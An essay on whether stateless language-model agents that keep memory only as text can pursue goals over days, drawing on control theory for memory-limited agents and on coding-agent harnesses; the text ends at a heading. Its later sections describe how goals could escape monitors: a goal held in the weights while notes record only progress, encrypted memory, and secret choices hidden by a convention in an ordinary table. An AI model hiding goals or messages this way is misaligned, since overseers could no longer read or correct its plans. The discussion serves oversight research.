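# Can a stateless policy with text as its only memory sustain long-horizon goals?

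## The question and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that continues a piece of text. Companies use these models to build agents, which are systems that carry out a task over many steps, such as repairing software by reading files, running commands and looking at the results. Some of these tasks take days, but the model keeps nothing between calls. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, compared such a model to a person with dense anterograde amnesia, who has knowledge and skills but cannot form new memories. This person can do simple office work from written instructions, but would have to leave themselves notes to finish a job that lasts a week.

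The comparison suggests that an agent, too, can pursue a goal for days only by writing down what it needs. If so, anyone who oversees agents has a considerable advantage, because people can read those notes. Whether the inference holds depends on what has to last and what counts as writing.

### How a language model produces text

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, typically of 32,000 to 128,000 entries. For example, "unhappiness" may become "un" and "happiness" (Roitman, 2026, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*). The model turns each token into a long list of numbers, passes these lists through a stack of layers, and outputs a probability for each token in the vocabulary being next. A decoding procedure then picks one token, often at random, weighted by those probabilities. The program appends that token to the input and runs the model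 again to get the next one. The weights, the billions of numbers set during training, stay the same throughout.

The activations are the numbers that the layers compute, and they depend only on the weights and the tokens so far. Earlier positions in the text influence later ones through attention. At each position, a layer computes a query, a key and a value, each a short list of numbers. It scores the current query *q* against the keys *K* of this and all earlier positions, then averages the values *V* from those positions using the weights softmax(*qK*ᵀ/√*d*). Here *d* is the number of entries in a key, and softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one.

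The keys and values of earlier tokens do not change as the text grows, so servers store them in a key-value cache. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how, with the cache, the computation needed to run the model behind Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, grows in proportion to the length of the conversation instead of its square. The cache helps only when the new input begins with exactly the same tokens as the old one. Deleting the cache loses no information, because the same weights would compute the same keys and values from the same tokens, but recomputing them takes time.

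### From a model to an agent

A program called the harness turns the model into an agent. In Codex, as Bolin describes it, the harness first assembles a prompt from general instructions, a list of available tools, some facts about the machine and the user's request. The model then outputs either a final message to the user or a tool call, such as a command that prints a file. If it outputs a tool call, the harness runs the command, appends the call and its result to the prompt, and sends the whole prompt to the model again. This repeats until the model outputs a final message, which can be hundreds of tool calls later. OpenAI's servers can store the previous exchange, but Codex does not use this option, so every request contains the whole conversation.

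The conversation cannot grow forever because every model has a context window, the largest number of tokens, input and output together, that one call can handle. Quality tends to suffer long before that limit. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* reports that models recall information less accurately as the number of tokens rises. The harness therefore has to select what text to include in each call, and several kinds of text must share the limited space.

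The chain of thought is the reasoning that a model writes before its answer or action. It is also called a scratchpad when the model uses it to hold intermediate results. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) separates two functions of this text, which are giving the model more computation when it makes a decision and leaving notes for later decisions. The test was a small file system in which background events locked and unlocked files. An agent built on the open model Qwen3-8B violated a lock in 22.8 percent of its attempts to move or delete a file when it acted without reasoning, and in about 2 percent when it reasoned first. Keeping earlier reasoning in the prompt made almost no difference over eight turns, but over sixteen turns it cut violations from 4.6 to 1.7 percent. The standard prompt format for this model deletes earlier reasoning by default, so a chain of thought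 serves as memory only if the harness keeps it.

External memory is stored outside the context window. In Anthropic's *Memory tool*, it is a directory that persists between sessions, where the model can create, read, change and delete files. *Externalization in LLM Agents*, a 2026 review, lists open files, working hypotheses, half-finished plans and checkpoints as things a coding agent might store externally. When the context window resets, the agent loses any of these it hasn't saved there.

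Compaction replaces a long context with a shorter summary. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model summarises the conversation, with instructions to preserve design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details. The agent then continues with that summary and the five files it opened most recently. The weakness of this method, according to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, is that the choice of what to keep is irreversible and nobody knows in advance which details a later step will need. The company's hosted agents therefore keep a complete log outside the context window, and the harness can fetch earlier events from it.

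Text memory means the context, scratchpad, summaries, notes, files and messages that a later call can read.

### A coding agent that works for three days

Mishra-Sharma (2026), in *Long-running Claude for scientific computing*, describes a real project of this kind. Over a few days, Anthropic's model Claude wrote a new version of a Boltzmann solver, a program that predicts statistical properties of the afterglow of the Big Bang. The goal was to match an established program, CLASS, to within 0.1 percent. The project relied on two files. CLAUDE.md contained the goals and the plan, and the harness puts it into the context at the start. CHANGELOG.md contained the agent's lab notes on current status, finished tasks, accuracy figures, and failed approaches.

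A simplified version is the running example here. An agent starts on Monday with the instruction to rewrite a scientific program so that it matches the original to 0.1 percent, and it finishes on Wednesday night. Its context fills up many times, and each time the harness compacts it. Twice, the computing job ends and a new session starts with an empty context. VentureBeat's *Anthropic says it solved the long-running AI agent problem* quotes an Anthropic post about long-running agents: "each new session begins with no memory of what came before". On Tuesday morning, the model receives CLAUDE.md and a one-line request to read CHANGELOG.md and take up the next task. One entry in CHANGELOG.md records that a numerical method failed because the equations were too stiff for it. Mishra-Sharma considers such entries important because without them later sessions repeat the same failed attempts.

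### The agent as a policy

In decision theory, an observation is what the agent receives at a given step, such as the output of a test. The hidden state is everything relevant that the observation does not show. In Mishra-Sharma's project, Claude tested its code for a while at only one setting of the cosmological parameters, so errors at other settings were part of the hidden state. A policy is a rule that maps the information available to the agent to its next action, possibly with some randomness. A partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, is a model that combines a world whose hidden state changes in response to actions, an agent that sees only observations, and a reward for good outcomes.

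Researchers commonly describe language-model agents in these terms. In *CoMAP* (2026), the agent draws its next action from π(· | *h*ₜ), where π is the policy and *h*ₜ = (*o*₁, *a*₁, …, *a*ₜ₋₁, *o*ₜ) is the full history of observations and actions up to step *t*. *Represented but Not Used* (2026) uses the same setup. This description fits a short task, in which the whole history stays in the prompt. The three-day agent has lost most of its history by Tuesday, and a formula from *From Storage to Experience* (2026), a survey of agent memory, describes it better. There the action comes from π(· | *I*, *o*ₜ, *m*ₜ), where *I* is the fixed instructions and *m*ₜ is whatever the agent has retrieved from its external memory. Anything specific to Monday can affect Wednesday's action only through one of these three inputs.

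The terms "stateless" and "memoryless" are easy to confuse. A stateless policy retains nothing between calls. A memoryless policy, in the theory of POMDPs, chooses actions using only its current observation of the world, and control theory has theorems on how much that restriction can reduce performance. The language model in the running case is stateless, but the agent as a whole is not memoryless, because the harness and the files return the model's earlier words to it as input.

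### What has to last

"Having a persistent goal" can mean three different things, and they make different demands on memory.

Goal content is what the agent aims at. In the running case, it is agreement to 0.1 percent, and it is stored in CLAUDE.md. Commercial products also store goals as text. According to Anthropic's *Keep Claude working toward a goal*, a Claude Code user can type a completion condition of up to 4,000 characters. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and the condition and judges whether the agent has met it. When the user resumes an interrupted session, the program restores the condition but resets the turn count. Codex has a similar mode. OpenAI's *Prompting* explains that the goal text there is both the starting prompt and the test of completion.

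Goal content can also come from the weights. If training has given a model a strong tendency to make tests pass by whatever means, that tendency is present in every call on all three days, even if no file mentions it. Claude can also change the goal the user wrote, since it can edit CLAUDE.md as it works.

Progress state is how far the agent has got and what comes next. The agent cannot get this from its weights, because training ended before the work began. It can get some of it without notes by rerunning the tests, reading the code or looking through the record of changes. But a failed approach may leave no trace in the finished code, so the agent needs the changelog to know it was tried. Progress notes also go out of date. In one of Mouseli and Moayedi's experiments, a note correctly described a file as unlocked, and then a new event locked it. When Qwen3-8B acted without fresh reasoning,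 it moved the locked file in 31 of 75 cases with its old notes in the prompt, and in 10 without them.

There is some evidence that models handle goal and progress separately. In *Goal Encoding in LLMs*, Sen Sharma, Todd and colleagues (2026) gave a 64-layer model prompts listing two to four programming sub-tasks. They found 122 attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention within a layer) whose output represented the next sub-task. They could obtain a correct description of that sub-task from these heads' output about nine times in ten, three tokens before the model began to write it. The representation persisted while the model wrote the code, which is puzzling because activations can reach a later position only through attention, and every such step uses up a layer. The researchers propose that the model frequently rereads the goal from the task description instead of carrying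 it forward, compares it with the progress visible in the context, and does what remains. When they changed what these heads read from the description halfway through a sub-task, the model switched to a different sub-task. All the prompts stated the goal, so the experiment does not show what happens when the goal is not written down.

A free choice is a decision that neither the weights nor the observations determined in advance. Suppose that on Monday the agent decides to keep back three parameter settings for a final check, and picks them at random. Nothing in the task favours these three. Wednesday's session can use them if the agent records them. If the agent leaves no trace of them, Wednesday's session can still pick three settings, but they would match Monday's only by luck.

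The choice of numerical method was different because the equations ruled one method out, and a later session could rediscover this by wasting some hours. Many decisions begin as free choices and then become observable. For example, a module's name is arbitrary when it is chosen, but once it appears in the code, every later session can read it there.

### Three versions of the claim

The idea that an agent must write its goals down comes in three strengths:

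1. Whatever persists between steps must pass through text.
2. People can read that text.
3. A monitor, meaning a person or program that checks the agent's text for signs of trouble, would notice the goal in it.

The first version is about architecture. It is most plausible when the weights are frozen and the harness passes only tokens from one call to the next, and even then it can apply only to what the weights do not already supply. It fails for a system that learns by further training, because what the system learns ends up in the weights. Herd lists such fine-tuning as one of three kinds of memory that developers could give to agents, along with managing the context and retrieving stored records.

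The second version does not follow from the first, and Codex is a counterexample of sorts. When a conversation gets too long, OpenAI's server returns a compacted version containing an encrypted item that, in Bolin's words, "preserves the model's latent understanding of the original conversation". The user's computer stores this item and sends it back with the next request, but the user cannot read it. Earlier reasoning is also sent encrypted, with a readable summary attached. OpenAI's server can decrypt the reasoning, so an agent's memory can be readable to the provider but not to the user.

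The agent in the running case could record its three secret settings without encryption by listing them first in an otherwise ordinary table of results. Anyone could read every character of the table, but a reader who did not know the convention would miss its second meaning.

The third version requires more than plain and honest prose. If the weights supply the goal, the notes may record only progress. An agent that cares more about passing tests than about accuracy would keep a changelog of completed tasks and passed tests, much like any other agent's. Notes can also change an agent's behavior without stating a goal. Herd imagines an agent whose memory holds both useful facts, such as which folder certain reports belong in, and the belief that "LLM agents are a type of person". A reader could understand that belief and still find it hard to predict what it would lead the agent to do.

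A monitor is also limited by the information it receives. The small model that checks goals in Claude Code runs no commands and opens no files, so it can judge only what has appeared in the conversation. Chains of thought, which a monitor could read instead, do not always reflect the computation behind an answer, as Mouseli and Moayedi note from earlier research. A monitor may also have a lot to read. In another Anthropic project that Mishra-Sharma mentions, Claude built a C compiler over roughly 2,000 sessions.

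## What control theory proves about acting with little or no memory

The game theorist Harold Kuhn distinguished perfect from imperfect recall in 1953, and control theorists have studied agents with a few memory states since the early 1970s. Their results show how much an agent can lose by forgetting, and how little memory it sometimes needs to do as well as an agent that remembers everything. These results hold for any policy, whether a lookup table, a neural network or a person carries it out.

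### The formal model

A POMDP has a set of hidden states, a set of actions and a set of observations. Kutay, Eryilmaz and Shroff (2026), in *Finite-Memory Control of POMDPs*, complete the definition with five items:

- *P*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*), the probability that the world moves from state *s* to state *s*′ after action *a*
- *O*(*y* | *s*), the probability of observation *y* in state *s*
- *r*(*s*, *a*), the reward for taking action *a* in state *s*
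- *ξ*, the probability distribution of the starting state
- *γ*, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less

At each step *t* the agent receives an observation *y*ₜ, chooses an action *a*ₜ and earns a reward *r*ₜ, and then the hidden state changes. The value of a policy is the expected sum *r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …. If the reward never exceeds 1 and *γ* is 0.9, for example, no policy can have a value above 10.

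The belief state *b*ₜ gives the probability of each hidden state in light of everything the agent has observed and done so far. The agent can compute it from the previous belief, its last action and the new observation:

*b*ₜ(*s*) = *O*(*y*ₜ | *s*) · Σₛ′ *P*(*s* | *s*′, *a*ₜ₋₁) *b*ₜ₋₁(*s*′) / *c*

The sum predicts how the world has changed since the last step, and the factor in front corrects the prediction using the new observation. The constant *c* makes the probabilities add up to one. Two histories that lead to the same belief have the same prospects, so an agent that keeps only its belief can do as well as one that keeps the whole history. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) states that a POMDP is equivalent to a fully observable problem whose states are beliefs. But a belief is a list of real numbers with infinitely many possible values, so a finite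 memory generally cannot store it exactly.

A memoryless policy draws its action *a*ₜ from a distribution *π*(· | *y*ₜ). A finite-state controller also has a memory state *z*ₜ, and it draws its action from *π*(· | *z*ₜ, *y*ₜ) and its next memory state from *φ*(· | *z*ₜ, *y*ₜ, *a*ₜ). With *B* bits of memory it has at most 2ᴮ memory states, so with zero bits it has only one and stores nothing. Kutay and colleagues let *π* and *φ* change from step to step, so the actions of even their zero-bit controller can depend on *t* as well as *y*ₜ. Most of the older work keeps *π* and *φ* fixed.

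### A corridor and one bit

Suppose an agent enters a corridor where a light at the entrance points left or right, each with probability one half. The agent then walks ten steps past identical walls and reaches a junction. It earns 1 if it turns the way the light pointed, and 0 otherwise. The agent can be at any of twelve places with either setting of the light, so there are 24 hidden states. But there are only four observations: left light, right light, wall and junction.

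Once the agent has seen the light, its belief assigns probability 1 to the correct turn, and seeing the walls doesn't change that. A memoryless policy cannot use this belief, so at the junction it turns left with some probability *p*. Its chance of being right is ½*p* + ½(1 − *p*), which is one half for any *p*. A controller with one bit of memory always turns correctly by setting the bit to 0 for a left light and 1 for a right light, leaving it unchanged at the walls, and reading it at the junction.

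This controller needs only one bit, however long the corridor is. An agent that stored its most recent observations would need room for twelve of them here and for a thousand in a thousand-step corridor. Meuleau, Peshkin and colleagues (1999) point out that a finite controller can remember only a finite number of events, but those events can be arbitrarily far in the past.

The example extends to a junction with *K* doors, where the light indicates one of them at random. A controller with *B* bits of memory has 2ᴮ memory states, and in each state there is one door it is most likely to choose. The correct door is among these with probability at most 2ᴮ/*K*. With sixteen doors, the controller needs four bits to always choose correctly, and with three bits it fails at least half the time.

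### When randomising helps

Tossing a coin can help an agent that faces the same decision several times without noticing, though it gains the agent nothing at the junction. The standard example comes from *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997). A driver has to take the second exit from a highway to get home, which has a payoff of 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, with a payoff of 0. A driver who misses both exits spends the night at a motel, with a payoff of 1. The two exits look the same, and the driver knows that at either one they won't remember whether they have already passed the other.

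If the driver cannot randomise, there are only two plans. Exiting whenever possible always ends at the first exit and pays 0, while never exiting pays 1. Neither plan gets the driver home, because that takes different actions at two places that look alike. Now suppose that the driver continues with probability *p* at each exit, using a fresh random draw each time. They get home by continuing once and then exiting, which has probability *p*(1 − *p*), and they reach the motel with probability *p*². The expected payoff is

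4*p*(1 − *p*) + *p*² = 4*p* − 3*p*²

A coin toss (*p* = ½) gives an expected payoff of 1.25. The payoff reaches its maximum of 4/3 at *p* = 2/3, where the slope of the formula, 4 − 6*p*, is zero. Even then the driver gets home only two times in nine. With one bit of memory, the driver can count the exits and get 4. Randomising therefore recovers only a ninth of the three-point gap between the motel and home.

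Piccione and Rubinstein call this inability to tell apart two points on the same path "absentmindedness". Following a 1957 result by John Isbell, they prove that randomising at the moment of decision can beat every fixed plan only when the agent is absentminded. In the corridor, the agent makes its one real choice at the junction, which it reaches only once, so some fixed choice is always as good as a random one.

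They also found that the driver's reasoning at an exit can conflict with the plan made beforehand. Suppose the driver planned never to exit and now arrives at an exit. It is equally likely to be either one, so leaving the highway seems to be worth ½·0 + ½·4 = 2, which is more than the 1 from the original plan. The driver now wants to change the plan despite having learned nothing new, since they knew they would reach an exit. Randomising does not remove the conflict. A driver who planned to continue with probability *p* = 2/3 should think it 60 percent likely that this is the first exit, and the same kind of calculation then favours continuing with probability 1/3. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, replied that planning and acting do involve different considerations, but that a careful analysis shows no inconsistency. The dispute is about how to reason at an exit, and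 on either view the best plan the driver can make at the bar is worth 4/3.

The forgetful driver can represent a group as well as one person. Isbell had in mind an organisation whose members share the same interests, act at different times and have trouble communicating, which also fits the separate calls of a language model. Piccione and Rubinstein assume that the driver has no external device to help keep track, so the driver cannot leave even a pencil mark on the dashboard.

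### How badly a memoryless policy can do

The driver can lose at most a few points by forgetting, but *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* (Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan, 1994) constructs a problem where the loss has no upper limit. The world has two hidden states that produce the same observation, and the agent has two actions. In each state, one action gives a reward of *R* and moves the world to the other state, while the other action gives −*R* and leaves the state unchanged. The two actions swap effects between the states.

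An agent that could see the state would earn *R* at every step, for a total of *R*/(1 − *γ*). A deterministic memoryless policy must repeat the same action forever, because the observation never changes. At best it earns *R* once and then loses *R* at every later step, for a total of *R* − *γR*/(1 − *γ*). A policy that chooses each action by a fair coin toss averages zero. With *R* = 1 and *γ* = 0.9, the three totals are 10, −8 and 0, and increasing *R* widens the gaps without limit.

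An agent that alternates between the two actions may lose *R* on the first step, but it earns *R* at every step after that, for a total of at least 8 in the numerical case. It does this without ever finding out which state the world started in. The agent needs only one bit of memory to record its last action. A clock would work just as well, since the agent could take one action at even steps and the other at odd ones. Singh and colleagues do not count a policy that uses a clock as memoryless, because knowing how much time has passed is a kind of memory.

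The computer scientist Michael Littman obtained related results in the same year. *Reinforcement Learning* (Kaelbling, Littman and Moore, 1996) illustrates them with a robot going from an office to a printer. When it leaves the office, it is likely to end up in one of two stretches of hall that look identical but require movement in opposite directions. A rule that always picks the same direction in the hall is wrong for one of the stretches, and a robot that ends up there never leaves, so the average number of steps to the printer is infinite. The best random rule is to go east with probability 2 − √2, about 0.6, and west otherwise. The robot then wanders somewhat but always arrives eventually.

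These are worst cases, picked to make the loss as large as possible. *Learning Policies with External Memory* (Peshkin, Meuleau and Kaelbling, 1999) notes that memoryless policies perform fairly well in many partially observable problems. The loss depends on whether situations that look the same call for different actions, how often those situations come up, and how much harm a wrong action does.

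### How many bits a task needs

Kutay and colleagues proved a lower bound on the loss of any controller with *B* bits of memory. The loss is the difference between the controller's value and that of the best policy with unlimited memory.

The proof uses a construction called a decision witness, which sorts the beliefs an agent might hold at some step *t* into *N* labelled groups. Beliefs with different labels require different actions when the current observation is the same. Beliefs with no clear best action get no label and are left out of the calculation. For each labelled belief, every other action must be worse than the best one by at least a fixed amount *η*, the action gap. In the corridor, the labels are "left" and "right", the observation is the junction, and the action gap is 1. To act well, the agent has to work out the label from its memory and the current observation.

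The bound says that the loss is at least

*γ*ᵗ · *η* · Pr(*E*) · max(0, (*H* − *I* − 1) / log₂ *N*)

Here Pr(*E*) is the probability that the agent is in one of the labelled situations at step *t*. *H* is the uncertainty about the label, in bits, after the current observation. *I* is the most that a memory of 2ᴮ states can reduce that uncertainty, and is at most *B* bits. The last factor is the residual ambiguity, the share of the label that the agent still cannot determine when it has to act.

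The bound is loose for the sixteen-door junction. With no memory, *H* is 4 bits and *I* is 0, so the last factor is 3/4, but the agent fails 15 times in 16. With two bits of memory, the factor drops to 1/4, but the true failure rate is 3/4. For the original corridor with two doors, the bound is (1 − 0 − 1)/1 = 0, which is uninformative because a memoryless agent is wrong half the time. The gap comes from the −1, which is introduced by Fano's inequality, a general theorem that converts uncertainty into a minimum error rate and is loose when there are few labels. Counting favourite doors gives the exact answer in this case, and Kutay and colleagues use a similar counting argument for the example in which their bound is exact.

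In that example an agent tracks an object that moves around a ring of *K* positions. The object starts at a random position and at each step moves by a random amount within a fixed range. With probability *q* the agent receives a beacon reading, which gives the position. Otherwise it receives an odometry reading, which gives only the latest move. The first reading is always a beacon. The agent earns 1 at each step if it names the position correctly. In the general version some readings get lost, but the bound is exact when none do and 2ᴮ divides *K*. The loss is then

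*γ*(1 − *q*)/(1 − *γ*) · (1 − 2ᴮ/*K*)

After a beacon, no controller makes a mistake. After an odometry reading, which arrives with probability 1 − *q*, the agent needs to know where the object was one step earlier. With a memory of 2ᴮ states, it can identify that position with probability at most 2ᴮ/*K*. Adding up the discounted losses from the second step onwards gives the factor *γ*/(1 − *γ*) in the formula.

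A controller can reach this limit by storing the remainder when it divides the position by 2ᴮ. On a ring of 16 positions with two bits, it keeps the position's remainder after division by 4. It can update this remainder exactly after every move, which always leaves four equally likely positions to guess from. With *γ* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.2, an agent with enough memory earns the full 10, and smaller memories do as follows:

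| Memory | Chance of being right after odometry | Loss | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 bits | 1/16 | 6.75 | 3.25 |
| 1 bit | 1/8 | 6.3 | 3.7 |
| 2 bits | 1/4 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| 3 bits | 1/2 | 3.6 | 6.4 |
| 4 bits | 1 | 0 | 10 |

The first bit adds only 0.45 and the fourth adds 3.6, because each extra bit doubles the number of positions that the controller can tell apart. An agent with half the bits it needs therefore performs much more like one with no memory than like one with enough. The early bits would add more if near misses were also rewarded, but here only the exact position is.

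The loss also depends on *q*. If beacons arrive 95 percent of the time, an agent with no memory loses only about 0.42 out of 10, and if they always arrive it loses nothing. In the general bound, *H* is zero whenever the current observation determines the label, so memory doesn't help. If that holds at every step, a memoryless policy is optimal. This would be true of the corridor if a sign at the junction repeated the light's direction. A coding agent can rerun a test, which is like a beacon, but it has to remember a setting that it picked at random on Monday, which is like the light at the entrance.

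Kutay and colleagues also built controllers on this principle, using a method called RECAP. It selects up to 2ᴮ representative beliefs in advance, and the controller stores only the index of one of them between steps. When an observation arrives, the controller uses it to update that belief, acts on the result, predicts the next belief and stores the index of the closest representative. When selecting the representatives, RECAP penalises merging beliefs that call for different actions.

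On five of eleven standard problems, RECAP with two to four bits of memory matched the average return of a planner that kept the full belief. It fell well short on a maze problem, scoring 0.60 with four bits against the planner's 2.08. On a space shuttle problem, RECAP with three bits scored 32.94, the same as the planner, while a controller that used three bits to store its latest observations scored 0. The choice of what to store can therefore matter more than the amount of memory, and the most recent information is often the wrong choice.

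### Finding a good policy is harder than having one

The bounds so far describe what the best controller of a given size can achieve. A second group of theorems shows how hard it is to find that controller. Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, which means that a fast method for it would also give a fast method for every problem whose solutions a computer can check quickly. Nobody knows such a method. Kaelbling and colleagues report that the problem is still NP-hard when the policy can make random choices.

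Adding a fixed amount of memory leaves the problem in the same class. *My Brain is Full* (Lusena, Li and colleagues, 1999) explains why by treating the memory of a controller with *k* memory states as part of the world. The hidden state becomes a pair (state of the world, state of the memory). The agent observes the memory along with its usual observations, and each action can also change the memory. The controller is now a memoryless policy in a larger POMDP, so results about memoryless policies apply to it.

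Finding the best policy is harder when memory is unlimited. Lusena and colleagues cite proofs that the problem is PSPACE-hard for a finite number of steps, which most researchers believe puts it well above NP. For an unlimited number of steps it is undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve it correctly for every POMDP. Badings and colleagues note that restricting the policy to finite memory makes the problem decidable again, though the resulting policy may be worse. That claim is safe when the number of memory states is fixed beforehand.

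In *POMDPs under Probabilistic Semantics*, Chatterjee and Chmelík (2013) studied controllers whose memory must be finite but can be any size. For rewards between 0 and 1, they asked whether some such controller can guarantee, with probability 1, a given long-run average reward. An algorithm can decide this when the target is the maximum average of 1, though in the worst case it takes time exponential in the size of the problem. The question is undecidable when the target is a threshold below 1.

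They also found a limit on how much memory the first of these objectives can require. If any finite controller achieves it in a POMDP with |*S*| states and |*A*| actions, then one with at most 2^(3|*S*| + |*A*|) memory states does too. For ten states and four actions, the limit is 34 bits of memory, which is very little to store but has far too many combinations to search one by one.

The hardness results apply to procedures that must work for all POMDPs. They do not imply that good policies are rare, large, or hard to recognise in a given case. The one-bit controller for the corridor, for example, is easy to write by hand. Even the undecidable questions about existence have a definite answer for each POMDP, but no single algorithm can find it for all of them.

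Simple search can also work well in practice. Lusena and colleagues tried three search methods on ten small problems. One of them, local search, starts with a random policy and keeps making small improvements. Surprisingly, the methods were more likely to reach an optimal policy when they had more memory states than such a policy needs, so a designer who knows that two states are enough may still do better by providing four.

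### Marks in the surroundings

Treating memory as part of the world is useful in proofs, and an agent can also store its memory there in practice. Peshkin and colleagues took the idea from insects, whose work changes their surroundings in ways that prompt further work. People do something similar when they write a grocery list or put a book by the door so they remember to take it. They change what they will perceive later so that they can act correctly on perception alone.

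Peshkin and colleagues gave a memoryless policy a set of external bits. At each step the policy receives the observation and the bits' current values, and its actions include setting and clearing the bits. In one test problem, a cart shuttles between a loading point and an unloading point. The cart cannot sense whether it is loaded, so the places in between look the same in both directions, and the correct move depends on which end it visited last. One external bit solves the problem. The policy sets the bit at the unloading point and drives right while it is set, then clears it at the loading point and drives left.

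From the outside, this agent is a finite-state controller. The bits are its *z*ₜ, and the part of the policy that writes them is its *φ*. Peshkin and colleagues observe that, with enough bits, the best memoryless policy for the inner component makes the whole agent behave optimally. But Meuleau and colleagues point out that acting optimally over an unlimited time may require infinite memory.

The equivalence is exact only if the agent can write and act in the same step. Peshkin and colleagues compared two designs. In one, every action also sets the entire memory, which takes no extra time but multiplies the number of actions by 2ᴸ for *L* bits. In the other, changing a bit is a separate action, which keeps the list of actions short but takes at least one step per change. The agent must also be able to rely on its marks. If something else in the environment can erase or alter them, the agent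 can trust them no more than any other observation of a changing world.

Learning to use such marks is difficult. Kaelbling and colleagues describe an earlier system that did learn to use one- and two-bit memory registers, but its creators found the approach unlikely to scale to more complex environments. *The act of remembering* (2020) reports an experiment in which an agent had to keep track of whether gravity was on or off. One external bit would have been enough, but neither of two standard learning algorithms used it consistently. Part of the trouble is that the agent can rewrite the bit at any time, whatever has happened. While the agent is still learning, a 1 may mean that gravity is off or may be left over from a random action, and the agent cannot tell which.

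## Text as the only memory: what can pass from one step to the next

A language model cannot carry internal state from one call to the next, but the agent built around it can store information as text because the harness feeds the model's earlier text back in. This makes the agent a controller with memory, so theorems about such controllers apply to it, including the theorem on external bits that let a memoryless policy act optimally.

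### The agent as a controller

In a language-model agent, the controller's memory state *z*ₜ is the text carried forward from earlier steps. The observation *y*ₜ is any new text from the environment, such as the output of a test. The model acts as the action rule *π*, since it reads both and outputs an action. It also carries out most of the update rule *φ*, because what it writes becomes part of the next memory state. The harness carries out the rest by appending tool results, cutting old messages and triggering compaction.

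The same structure appears within a single answer. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the production of text as

*S*ₖ₊₁ = *S*ₖ ⊕ *M*(*S*ₖ)

Here *S*ₖ is the text so far, *M* is the model and ⊕ appends the new token. The decoding procedure makes *M* random, so they treat the random seed as part of the input to each call.

In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) describe whole actions in a similar way. An ordinary agent has *s*ₜ₊₁ = *s*ₜ ∥ (*a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), so it appends every action and observation to the text until the context window is full. They trained models called StateLM for which *s*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*s*ₜ, *a*ₜ, *o*ₜ), where *F* can also remove text. A StateLM model reads part of a long document, writes a note of the important points, and then deletes the passage from its context.

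A context window holds a limited number of tokens from a limited vocabulary, so it can contain only finitely many texts. If the disk is also finite, the agent is strictly a finite-state controller. In the running case, the agent's memory state on Tuesday morning is CLAUDE.md, CHANGELOG.md and everything else on the disk that it might open.

### How much a note can hold

A note of *N* tokens from a vocabulary of *V* entries can be any of *V*ᴺ texts, so it can store at most *N* log₂ *V* bits. With a vocabulary of about 152,000, roughly the size that Alibaba's Qwen models use, each token can store up to 17.2 bits. A 1,000-token note can therefore hold at most about 17,200 bits, far more than the four bits needed at the junction with sixteen doors.

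Almost all of those texts are gibberish, so a readable note holds much less information. But even at one bit per token, a 1,000-token note could record 250 separate choices among sixteen doors, so size is rarely the constraint. The agent is much more likely to fail because it didn't write down what it needed, the harness dropped the note, or no later call read it.

Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *MEMENTO*, ran into the first of these problems when they made training data for models that summarise their own reasoning. They divided 228,000 pieces of reasoning into blocks averaging about 1,150 tokens, and had a language model compress each block into a note of about 194 tokens. A note of that length can hold up to 3,300 bits. In a separate call, a language model graded the notes on whether they kept the formulas, values and methods that later steps would need. Only 28 percent of first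 drafts passed, often because they lacked a crucial formula or an intermediate value. Feedback from the grader raised the pass rate to 92 percent. Further rounds of feedback made the notes longer but barely improved them.

Liu and colleagues found that a smaller, better-chosen context can work better than a larger one. On questions about long documents, their StateLM models used a quarter as much active context as ordinary versions and were 5 to 12 points more accurate on average. On a benchmark of difficult research questions, the best StateLM model scored 52 percent, compared with around 5 percent for ordinary models. Some of that difference must come from the extra training, which taught the models to search as well as to take notes.

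A note also has to be read back into the context. According to Anthropic's *prompt caching* guide for Claude Code, the program reads the main CLAUDE.md at the start of a session. If a user edits the file during the session, Claude Code keeps using the old version until the conversation is compacted or cleared, or the session restarts.

### Why stored activations add nothing to the text

The activations are far larger than the text. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (Qasim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the key-value cache of Gemma 3-4B, a small Google model, takes up 136 kilobytes per token, or about 1.1 million bits. The token itself carries fewer than 20 bits. One might suspect that a goal could persist in the cache without appearing in the text.

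In a standard transformer, the architecture behind most language models, it cannot. Let *θ* be the weights and *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ the tokens so far. The argument goes up through the layers:

1. Before the first layer, the model replaces each token with a list of numbers, or vector, that *θ* assigns to it. The vector at position *p* depends only on *θ* and *x*ₚ.
2. Suppose that, at the input to some layer, the vector at each position *p* depends only on *θ* and *x*₁, …, *x*ₚ. The layer multiplies these vectors by fixed matrices to get queries, keys and values, and rotates the queries and keys by an angle that depends on the position. Attention at *p* combines results from positions up to *p*, and the rest of the layer works on each position separately. The layer's output at *p* therefore also depends only on *θ* and *x*₁, …, *x*ₚ.
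3. The same step applies to every layer in turn. The whole cache *C*ₜ is therefore some fixed function *f*(*θ*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ).

In the language of information theory, *H*(*C*ₜ | *θ*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = 0: once the weights and the text are known, no uncertainty about the cache remains. It follows that for any goal, plan or secret *G*,

*I*(*C*ₜ; *G* | *θ*, *x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = 0

Someone who has the weights and the text learns nothing more about *G* from the cache. Qasim and colleagues derived a closely related result and tested it on six models with 135 million to 4 billion parameters. They generated 30 tokens with the cache and 30 without it, always taking the most probable token, and got identical text.

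The only random step in this process is the decoding procedure's selection of a token, which is then added to the text. Any choice that the activations represent but the model has not yet written down is therefore determined by the existing text and the weights. The next call recomputes that choice if it receives the same text, but may not if the harness has replaced the text with a summary.

The result is about information and does not address how hard that information is to extract. Someone who reads the agent's files usually does not have the weights, and someone who has both would still have to interpret a million bits per token.

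### Testing the assumptions

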